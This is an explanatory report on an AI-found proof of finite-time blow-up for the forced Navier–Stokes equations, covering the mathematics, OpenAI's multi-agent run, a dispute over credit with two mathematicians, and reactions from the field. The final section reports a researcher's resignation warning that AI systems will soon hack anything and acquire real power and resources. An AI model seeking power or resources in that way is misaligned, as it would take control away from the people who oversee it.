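The official description of the problem, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), summarises what mathematicians had proved. In two dimensions, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth. In three dimensions, it stays smooth for at least a short time, and forever if the initial velocity is small enough. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions in a weaker, averaged sense always exist, but not that they remain smooth. Nobody could rule out a blow-up, also called a singularity, in which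 the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time.

### The four official statements

Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements, to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What a solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth initial flow has a solution that stays smooth forever |
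| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Unlimited three-dimensional space | Any smooth force | For some smooth initial flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force | The same |

"Smooth" means that the velocity, its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on without end all exist and vary continuously. In A and C the initial velocity must also fade quickly with distance, and the fluid's total kinetic energy must stay bounded. The force in C and D must be smooth too, and must fade with time.

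Fefferman asked for a proof of only one of the four statements, so a proof of C resolves the prize problem as posed. But C does not contradict A, because a carefully chosen force might make one particular flow break down even if every unforced flow stays smooth. OpenAI's proof therefore left the unforced question open. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard that question as the real problem.

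On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled the unforced case by releasing a proof, made with heavy use of AI and accompanied by a Lean formalization, that an unforced flow can blow up. As Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact flow lies close to it. According to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), their initial flow is smooth and confined to a bounded region. It therefore meets the conditions of statement A, and its blow-up refutes that statement. The result also proves C a second time, since a force of zero counts as smooth.

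### The theorem

The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is about a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that makes the fluid's maximum speed grow without bound as time approaches 1 (in arbitrary units). Before then, the flow is smooth and its kinetic energy stays within a fixed limit.

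Statement C requires that no smooth solution exists, so the proof uses a uniqueness argument to show that one flow with unbounded speeds rules out every smooth solution. Any smooth solution with the same force, the same start and bounded energy must agree with OpenAI's flow at every moment before time 1. Its speeds would then also be unbounded, which is impossible for a smooth solution. Statement D follows because the motion stays within a bounded region, so a copy of it fits into each cell of a repeating pattern.

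OpenAI also published Lean files covering C, D and a separate result on the Euler equations, according to the description on codeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written proof differ in places, so the Lean check establishes the theorem but not every line of the written proof. The written proof runs to more than 160 pages, slightly longer than the kind of proof that Buzzard thought in July was beyond AI.

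The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance at every scale, but a real fluid consists of molecules. Near a singularity the equations stop describing the real fluid, so the theorem does not mean that water can move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* identified no immediate practical consequences.

### A vortex that speeds up without gaining energy

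OpenAI's flow is a vortex. Near the middle of its core, fluid spirals in towards the axis and then leaves along it, upwards on one side of a dividing layer and downwards on the other. Without friction, a parcel of fluid's distance from the axis multiplied by its speed around the axis would stay constant, so halving the distance would double the speed. Friction carries some of this rotation outwards, and the inflow has to keep replacing it. The fluid also has to leave along the axis, because it is incompressible and can't pile up in the middle.

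Bounded energy does not limit the speed. For example, the energy of a spinning column is proportional to speed² × radius² × length. If the length stays fixed while the radius halves and the speed doubles, the energy is unchanged, because speed² quadruples and radius² falls to a quarter. After ten such steps, the speed is 1,024 times as high and the energy is still the same. Infinitely many steps can also fit into a finite time. If the first takes three seconds and each later one takes a quarter as long as the one before, they take four seconds in total.

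Fluid leaves through the ends of the column in this example, as it does in OpenAI's vortex, so neither holds the same fluid throughout. But the length of OpenAI's core also shrinks, a little more slowly than its radius. OpenAI expresses the sizes and speeds as powers of τ, the time left before the singularity. These powers involve a small fixed number h between 0 and 1/100. The last column of the table gives them for h = 0.005, a value chosen here only as an example.

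| Property of the core | Scale | Change when τ becomes 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 100 times smaller |
| Length | τ^(1/2 − h) | About 95 times smaller |
| Volume | τ^(3/2 − h) | About 955,000 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) | About 105 times greater |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | About 87 times smaller |

The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. The volume shrinks fast enough to outweigh the rising speed, so the energy falls towards zero while the speed grows without bound.

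OpenAI's announcement compared the lengthening vortex to spaghetti, which is right about the eventual shape but misleading about how quickly it appears. Over any imaginable stretch of time, the core mostly just gets smaller. Its ratio of length to radius grows like τ^(−h), where τ is the time left and h is less than 1/100, so τ has to fall by a factor of more than 10³⁰ before the ratio doubles.

The difference between the two rates is slight but important. If the core shrank equally in all directions and its speed grew exactly like τ^(−1/2), the flow would keep the same shape as it collapsed. Lei and Ren (2026) point out in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* that earlier theorems strongly constrain such exact solutions when there is no force. With h above zero, the speed grows faster than τ^(−1/2), which mathematicians call a type II blow-up. The unforced blow-up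 found in November is type I.

The vortex also fits what some specialists had expected a blow-up to look like. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* described a February 2026 preprint proving that practically no blow-up of the frictionless Euler equations with symmetry around an axis would survive adding friction. Vlad Vicol of New York University, one of its authors, concluded that a Navier–Stokes blow-up would have to arise from "some kind of interplay" between friction and flow. In OpenAI's core, friction across the radius stays as important as the inflow right up to the singularity, so it helps to set the vortex's shape from the start.

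### Keeping the outside force smooth

Any incompressible flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if one is free to choose the force. A mathematician can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, add up the other terms of the equation, and define the force f as their sum. Usually f becomes infinite too, so the flow doesn't prove statement C. In OpenAI's flow, the other terms each grow roughly a millionfold whenever τ becomes 10,000 times smaller. They have to cancel so precisely that their sum and all its derivatives stay finite.

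In the core, OpenAI's profile makes the largest terms in the equations balance. Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, at a speed that falls with distance and changes only through friction. This outer flow solves the equations exactly and needs no outside force. Joining the two regions leaves an imbalance in the ring between them, where the outside force would have to grow without bound to hold the vortex together.

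OpenAI's construction uses the fluid's own motion to supply the missing force. It adds small ripples, called pulses in the paper, to the flow in the ring. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum it carries does not. If fluid moving outwards circles slightly faster than its surroundings, and fluid moving inwards circles slightly slower, both movements carry rotation outwards, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The construction sets how much momentum the pulses carry into and out of each part of the ring so that it cancels the part of the imbalance that would have become infinite.

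An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the vortex, where neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. This sliding also gradually shortens the pulse's wavelength. Friction acts more strongly on short waves, so it eventually overtakes the growth and the pulse dies away. As the singularity approaches, the construction uses pulses on ever smaller scales of space and time.

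The missing force has two parts, one around the axis and one along it. The strength of a pulse's effect depends on the square of its height, which can't be negative, so a single family of pulses can push in only one direction. OpenAI used two families that push in different directions and shaped the vortex so that the required force always lay between those two directions. It also gave the core a slight upward bias, because the mechanisms that make pulses grow would fail at the middle height of a perfectly symmetrical vortex.

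Even then the cancellation is only approximate, because the pulses disturb one another and the background flow. The proof corrects the remaining error, computes the new error the correction creates, and repeats. On the paper's measure of quality, the first approximation scores 1/5 and each round adds 1/10. Because the quality rises without limit, the force that remains after infinitely many rounds vanishes at the singularity faster than any power of the scale.

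The outside force and all its derivatives fall to zero at the place and moment where the speed becomes infinite, which counts against the objection that the force causes the blow-up. In November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) strengthened this answer by showing that the same kind of singularity occurs with a force as small as one likes. Lei and Ren started from a time shortly before the blow-up, when the fluid is already moving, and rescaled the flow.

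In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) found that close to every smooth flow there is another that starts with the same velocity and blows up. To construct it, they brought the fluid to rest at one spot and inserted a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there, so that the vortex and the surrounding flow could not disturb each other. For a fluid that starts at rest, forces that cause blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force, provided that the measure of closeness gives little weight to fine detail.

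None of this reduces the force to exactly zero. A tiny force can matter when the flow amplifies small disturbances, and OpenAI's vortex depends on such amplification. Without the force, the flow might never blow up, so the unforced result needed a separate proof.

### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade

For a long time, few specialists expected a proof of this kind. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a blow-up of the Euler equations inside a cylinder. Most later work also used a computer to find a likely blow-up, then accounted for every possible error. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, instead used pure analysis in his 2021 dissertation.

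The two men build a singular flow out of infinitely many layers, each well behaved. Tao (2026) explained the strategy in general terms in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The construction begins with a broad flow that obeys the equation with some force. Shortly before the intended blow-up, it adds a small correction with a much shorter wavelength, chosen to require very little extra force. Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that the broad flow then amplifies the fine one exponentially until the fine one dominates, just in time to amplify a still finer layer. Martínez-Zoroa calls the result an "infinite cascade".

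The cascade lacked a smooth force. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose each layer's force were half as strong as the last and varied over a distance ten times shorter. The total force would stay finite, but each layer's force would be five times steeper than the one before, so the steepness would grow without limit. For the total to be perfectly smooth, the strength has to fall faster than any power of the wavelength.

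By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. With a third mathematician, Zheng, they obtained another for Navier–Stokes equations with weakened friction, as Lei and Ren recounted in September. They also obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for a simpler equation that describes flow through porous material. Buckmaster and Alpöge then used a variant of the method to do the same for the Euler equations. In his longer post, published the night before OpenAI's announcement, Tao said this variant had a high likelihood of extending to Navier–Stokes as well.

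Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's system, like Buckmaster and Alpöge, relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The two constructions have much in common, since both use a background flow to amplify fine ripples and proceed through ever shorter scales. In OpenAI's construction, the force falls off faster than any power of the scale.

However, the ripples have different roles. According to Tao, the fine layers in the cascade barely affect the broader flow, and they take over one after another as the blow-up approaches. In OpenAI's proof, the vortex core becomes infinitely fast, and the pulses act back on the broader flow strongly enough to cancel its unwanted force. OpenAI's paper links this use of ripples to earlier work on the Euler equations by Daneri and Székelyhidi, and its review of previous research does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

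Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that blow-up with an outside force was a promising route, and how amplification could keep that force small. The agents did more than add a missing last step to the cascade, since the vortex and the way its pulses balance it are a different construction. Lei and Ren, who rebuilt the proof in a simpler form, kept two ideas that they identified as OpenAI's, the pair of pulse families and a way to adjust the vortex in one place without upsetting the pressure and momentum elsewhere. They dropped the endless rounds of correction, which turned out not to be essential.

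### The run from 1 to 6 September

Anyone can check the proof, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's account of how the system found it, because the model is unreleased. OpenAI said it had been training the model since 28 August and that the model's performance on internal tests, including mathematics, was unprecedented. The model was still in training when the company announced the proof. OpenAI did not say whether it had started from scratch on 28 August or was training an existing model further. The second seems more likely, because the company set the model to work on the hardest open problems in mathematics only four days later.

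On Tuesday 1 September, after hearing the rumours, OpenAI launched groups of agents on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. OpenAI said it monitored and isolated them as it does in its other tests of advanced models.

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove statement A or B and others to prove C or D. This ensured that some agents would look for a blow-up whatever the others believed, so nobody had to guess in advance whether the equations break down.

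The list also included some problems that OpenAI thought were easier, such as whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found an unforced blow-up. OpenAI said the result surprised its researchers. The question is not on the Clay institute's list, but Fefferman had called it open and very important, and it concerns the same kind of breakdown as the Navier–Stokes problem.

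Because of the Euler result, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now its most promising target. It moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. When a further-trained version of the model became available, the company switched the agents to it. The group that eventually succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The successful group was working from such prompts when it found the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the researchers waited for the Euler result before shifting their resources, as their account implies, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38 of those hours. Astra's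 17 hours on the Lean version brought the total to 105 hours, a little over four days.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages in solving Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents did the work, each averaged about 13 million tokens and 270 messages. These averages are rough, because 10,000 is the approximate size of one group at work, and other groups may have contributed to the totals. The agents did long stretches of work between messages, sending one for about every 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. An agent that sent 270 messages over the full 88 hours would have averaged one about every 20 minutes.

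The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. In its announcement, OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other open prize problems. The run therefore shows that the system could solve one problem of this difficulty, but not that it could do so reliably.

OpenAI's executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that he estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. That is more than the $1 million prize and appears to exclude the cost of training the model.

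### What people decided

Human researchers made the strategic decisions. They chose the problems, split the versions of Navier–Stokes among the groups and included the Euler equations as an easier test. After the Euler result, they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and show the agents the Euler solution. They also replaced the model during the run and had the groups' insights pooled. Some of these decisions required mathematical judgement, especially the decision to treat a frictionless blow-up as a sign that the problem with friction was within reach.

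The agents did the mathematics rather than carrying out a human plan for the proof. OpenAI mentions no step of the argument that came from a person, and says its later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. Agents also produced the Euler solution, which was the most important hint the researchers gave.

People directed the agents' work by moving them, updating them and giving them one another's best ideas. OpenAI didn't report a comparison run without this direction, so it is impossible to tell whether the agents would have reached the proof without it. The company said the milestone represented "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers".

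## 7 September onwards: the dispute over credit and the checking of the proof

At 11:58 p.m. New York time on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published three results that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved with the help of AI models. Scientific American called the most important one, on the Euler equations, a monumental achievement in its own right. Buckmaster also posted a four-page statement about his dealings with OpenAI, which started a public quarrel over credit.

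### Buckmaster and Alpöge's results

All three results show that a smooth outside force can make a fluid equation blow up. One is about fluid seeping through a porous material, such as water through sand. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved a blow-up for this case, and *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which Matei Coiculescu wrote with them, adapts their construction to a force smooth in both space and time. Another is about the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe warm fluid rising and cool fluid sinking. The third is about the Euler equations, for fluid swirling around an axis in three dimensions. The flow starts out smooth, and the force and all its rates of change stay bounded up to and including the moment of blow-up.

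The collaboration had lasted about a year. Progress was slow until 15 August, when the pair obtained the Boussinesq and Euler results. They had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. They used several companies' models, mainly Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. For the porous-material paper, they supplied the ideas for adapting the construction, and the models tracked the constants and wrote most of the text.

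The first proof that Alpöge sent Buckmaster was written by a model, and Buckmaster called it "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two men had planned to spend weeks making the papers readable, but they published early because word of their work had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop". They also believed they had found a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened friction, but held it back because the Lean check was unfinished. They did not claim to have solved the prize problem.

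### What Buckmaster alleged

On Thursday 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. A rumour was spreading that Anthropic had resolved a major open problem, and Alpöge had received tips that OpenAI knew about the pair's progress. Buckmaster said that the collaboration was personal, that he paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, and that the pair would publish soon. His email, which he later reproduced in full, did not name the equations. The mathematician replied the same day that details would be useful "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power.

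Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week, but on Sunday 6 September OpenAI asked to speak to him that day. He had two calls with the mathematician and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. They told him that an internal model had proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the word "forced" a "bright red flag". He and Alpöge had quietly chosen that route, he knew of almost nobody else working on it, and he did not believe that a model given only the problem statement would find it in a few days.

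Buckmaster also thought OpenAI had misdescribed the work. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", but during the calls Buckmaster learned that a team had worked on it, had tried easier problems first and had used Codex to write prompts. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, which did not address training, and he got no answer when he asked again.

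According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two offers. The pair could post their Euler result and let OpenAI post its Navier–Stokes result the next day, or Buckmaster alone could write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and crediting it to OpenAI's model. He wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in that way. He said the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which he took as a threat.

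Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used the pair's data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything". Many retellings left this out. One of the most popular summaries on X, collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), ended with his unanswered question about training and implied that the lack of an answer was an admission.

### OpenAI's reply

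OpenAI agreed that a rumour had prompted its effort, but said it realised only later that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a prize problem and "were curious if ours could do it too".

It is unclear how much the rumour could have revealed. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, spent a weekend trying to trace it and found that none of the OpenAI staff spreading it could name a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original version Claude had proved the Navier–Stokes and Hodge conjectures "true". For Navier–Stokes, that would mean flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what both teams later found. If OpenAI heard only that version, it got no useful hint. But Glazer's information was second-hand, and the tips Alpöge received suggest that OpenAI may have known more.

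Buckmaster's "red flag" is weak evidence of copying. Fefferman's official description lists forced blow-up as one of the ways to solve the problem, and OpenAI said it assigned all the official versions to its agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their work, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. A system that tried every version could have taken the same route without any information about the pair.

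OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, added that nobody had looked at their prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI also maintained that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's, but Scientific American, reporting on the company's press briefing, said the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Both descriptions are partly right, because both teams used a smooth force but built different flows.

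OpenAI's own account of the run supports Buckmaster about human input to the strategy, since people chose the problems, moved the agents and pooled their ideas. Bubeck's defence was about the mathematics itself. He said nobody on the team knew fluid dynamics at research level, so they could not have contributed much to the proof.

Bubeck wrote that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from the authorship of his own work. He admitted saying things would be simpler if Alpöge were not an Anthropic employee, but said he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which he thought a rival's employee should not author. He also claimed that Alpöge and Buckmaster had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster had said that neither employer was officially involved in the work.

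The disagreement over authorship is narrower than it first appeared, because even in Buckmaster's account, the paper he was to write alone was about OpenAI's result. But it would have given him credit that his collaborator could not share.

Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and said he had retracted it immediately. He said he had made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press.

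The best evidence for OpenAI's good intentions is Bubeck's first text message to Alpöge, because he wrote it before the quarrel. In it he promised that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI said it believed then that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. When it learned on the calls that they had instead solved the forced Euler problem, it recognised their priority on that. Altman wrote that Bubeck and the rest of the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

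### The two timelines

| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–22 August | They prove forced blow-up for Euler and check it in Lean | Recognises their priority | Agreed |
| 28 August | No account | Starts training its new internal model | Known only from OpenAI |
| 1 September | They say OpenAI sent its first prompt after word of their work reached it | Launches its agents after hearing that two prize problems have fallen | Agreed that a rumour came first; unknown what it revealed |
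| 2–4 September | Buckmaster emails OpenAI on the 3rd and declines to meet on the 4th | Bubeck says Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee on the 2nd | Compatible accounts |
| 5–6 September | Buckmaster hears of the proof on the 6th and declines two offers | Has a proof on the 5th and a Lean check on the 6th, then offers a joint release | Agreed that OpenAI made offers; contested what Bubeck said about Alpöge and meant about Buckmaster's career |
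| 7–8 September | They publish shortly before midnight on the 7th | Publishes about twelve hours later | Agreed |

OpenAI's announcement describes contact with the pair only after the Lean check on 6 September. Buckmaster says an OpenAI mathematician had been asking him for details since the 3rd, when the agents were already running. If so, the company left out an exchange that matters to the dispute.

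OpenAI said it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its result on the Euler problem, which its agents had worked on for about 50 hours. If they started on 1 September, the company cannot have made that decision before the 3rd, the day Buckmaster's email arrived. The timing may be a coincidence, given OpenAI's explanation and the fact that the email did not mention Navier–Stokes. The agents' logs could help settle this, and The Next Web listed their release among the things still needed.

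The two sides agreed on who proved which theorem first, but not on what happened in the private conversations. On 21 November, Faisal was still reporting both the accusation and the denial, but had simplified Buckmaster's complaint into a claim that OpenAI had built on the pair's Euler work.

### Using AI tools for unpublished work

OpenAI conceded that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. De-identifying data removes names and other details that point to a person, but it leaves mathematical ideas intact. A model could therefore learn a technique from someone's drafts without anyone at the company opening them, so OpenAI could have benefited from the pair's data even if it is telling the truth about not having accessed it.

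There are reasons to doubt that the new model benefited much from the pair's drafts. The pair made their breakthrough less than two weeks before OpenAI started training the model, so drafts containing it would have had to enter the training data quickly. Earlier drafts had more time, but the finished proofs are quite different, and OpenAI's Euler result did not use a force at all. A general hint, such as that a smooth force was worth trying, would be much harder to detect, but it was also available in published papers.

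Researchers can reduce this risk through their choice of account and settings. According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had publicly established which products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used, or whether their data was eligible for training. Willison complained that AI companies do not explain what they mean by using customers' data to "improve model performance", so researchers cannot judge how much they are giving away.

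Privacy settings do not protect against rumours. Willison compared the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone with AI agents to find it. A mathematician who tells a colleague that a famous problem is nearly solved may now prompt a company to spend millions of dollars trying to solve it first. Before AI, a rival would usually also have needed years of expertise. Bubeck said in his defence that his team lacked expertise in fluids, which shows how much less a rival now needs it.

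The obvious response for researchers is to say less and publish sooner. Buckmaster and Alpöge did publish sooner when they released their proof of unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up in November, and Buckmaster explained that "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting". Tao found the proof's general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work to become a professionally written proof. Faisal reported that the pair initially withheld a numerical file the proof relies on and published only its hash, a short digital fingerprint. Publishing a hash lets researchers show later that they already had a file, without revealing its contents.

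### Mathematicians' reactions

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" that the problem was solved, and named Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award for mathematicians under 40. Martínez-Zoroa said that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", but that he was delighted for Buckmaster.

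In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published on 10 September, the European Mathematical Society called OpenAI's solution "a milestone in the history of mathematics". The society traced the solution's strategy to work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng listed in the OpenAI paper's references. It wanted the profession to settle how to assign authorship and credit when people and machines work together, and it called the model's secrecy a "major problem" for open science. Even so, it joined in "admiration and celebration" of the achievement.

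In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objected that the proof paper's title page names only "OPENAI" as its author, which makes it impossible to tell who contributed the strategy, the intermediate steps and the final argument. The objection is practical as well as about fairness, because readers of a conventional paper can at least ask its authors where an idea came from.

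OpenAI had already faced complaints about credit in August, when three mathematicians objected to how the company presented ten results from Astra. One of them, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said a result on sphere packing relied on his 2016 paper, and accused the company of "running roughshod" over earlier work. OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice.

Tao applied the phrase "a remarkable achievement" only to Buckmaster and Alpöge's results. He saw no obstacle in principle to extending their method to Navier–Stokes, but wrote that an extension forced through with enormous computing power did not particularly interest him. He regards solving problems as "only a proxy goal" and understanding as the real aim. Before either side published, he had proposed that AI companies compete to announce the first new mathematical insight.

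Tao's deeper worry was that famous problems might run out. He compared them to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of radioactive contamination and nobody can make any more. People learn by working on an open problem for decades, and a machine's solution can end that work before it produces its by-products. Tao suggested that mathematicians might have to declare some kinds of problem off-limits to automated solvers. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, had warned in August that AI discoveries "risk decapitating entire fields".

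On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists signed an open letter along similar lines. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Taylor Voss, 2026) reports that they criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding. The criticism does not fit OpenAI's proof well on verification, since the company waited for a complete Lean check before announcing the proof, but it is stronger on attribution and understanding.

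Buckmaster was more excited about the technology than many of his supporters were. He had meant to announce that a mathematician and a language model could now do this kind of work in a month, a development he compared to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. He regretted having to write about OpenAI instead.

### The argument that OpenAI solved the wrong problem

Later in September, the discussion turned to the outside force. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that OpenAI had settled the prize problem but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Most specialists had been trying to find a blow-up that a fluid produces by itself. Córdoba disagreed that including a force was artificial, because every real fluid is subject to outside forces such as gravity.

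On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's construction does not blow up if the force is removed. Lei and Ren describe a theorem of this kind by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol. Under certain bounds on the flow, a shrinking vortex core stays smooth if the force is analytic, meaning that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. This includes the case with no force, because zero is analytic. OpenAI's force is not analytic because it acts only in a bounded region, and an analytic force that is zero outside such a region would be zero everywhere.

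This supports Silvestre's distinction and weakens Córdoba's defence, since gravity is nothing like the finely adjusted force that OpenAI's vortex needs. It does not count against the proof as an answer to the prize problem. Howlett wrote that only a completely new idea could take the result further. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof used a different kind of blow-up.

### Checking the proof

On 8 September, OpenAI released its paper and the Lean files. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that because the files are public, anyone can run the check without relying on the company's word. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then compared the Lean version with the written one and found differences.

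Lei and Ren, two mathematicians in Shanghai, gave the proof its most thorough human examination. They first wrote a two-part exposition of OpenAI's construction, and on 27 November posted a self-contained, simplified proof of the theorem. They treat all the corrections within a range of neighbouring scales as the unknown in a single equation, instead of making corrections in repeated rounds as OpenAI's proof does. They show that this equation has exactly one solution nearby, then join the solutions from overlapping ranges.

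Besides simplifying the proof, Lei and Ren stated and proved the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, so readers no longer have to rely on how OpenAI worded it in Lean. Within three months of the original proof's release, they also understood the argument well enough to rebuild it and discard parts of it. This partly answers the fear that a machine's proof would teach mathematicians nothing, although the rebuilt proof took two specialists more than 100 pages.

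### The unclaimed prize

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million. The only reason it gave for publishing the result was to report on its models' progress. Altman said the company had also offered to suggest that Buckmaster and Alpöge receive the money. That would have been strange, because in September the pair had solved only the frictionless problem.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, and its two-year waiting period has yet to run. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution must first appear in an approved academic outlet, so posting a paper on a company's website does not start that period. The institute also requires broad acceptance based on understanding, and Lei and Ren's work helps OpenAI's proof towards that. Buckmaster and Alpöge's unforced proof also satisfies the official wording, so the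 institute may eventually have to choose between them and OpenAI. OpenAI came first but does not want the money, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's later proof solved the problem that most specialists cared about.

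## 8 September onwards: Jacob Coxon's resignation and his warning of extinction

On the evening of 8 September, hours after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

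News reports usually called Coxon an Anthropic researcher, but he had been one for only four months and was leaving when he posted the warning. He worked on making models more capable, so he could speak from experience about how fast they were improving and what colleagues said in private, but he did not specialize in controlling them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence of his sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. Axios also called him a whistleblower, which is misleading because he told the outlet that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors and only feared that it would.

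### Whether Coxon was talking about the proof

Coxon came closest to mentioning the proof when he wrote that AI systems would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". In the same passage, quoted by Fortune (2026), he added that everyone had witnessed the progress in each of these areas. Readers who had seen the mathematical news that afternoon could easily have connected it with his warning. Coxon posted at about 8 p.m. in New York, eight hours after OpenAI's announcement, so he had time to hear the news himself. The posting time comes from the post's identification number, in which X encodes it.

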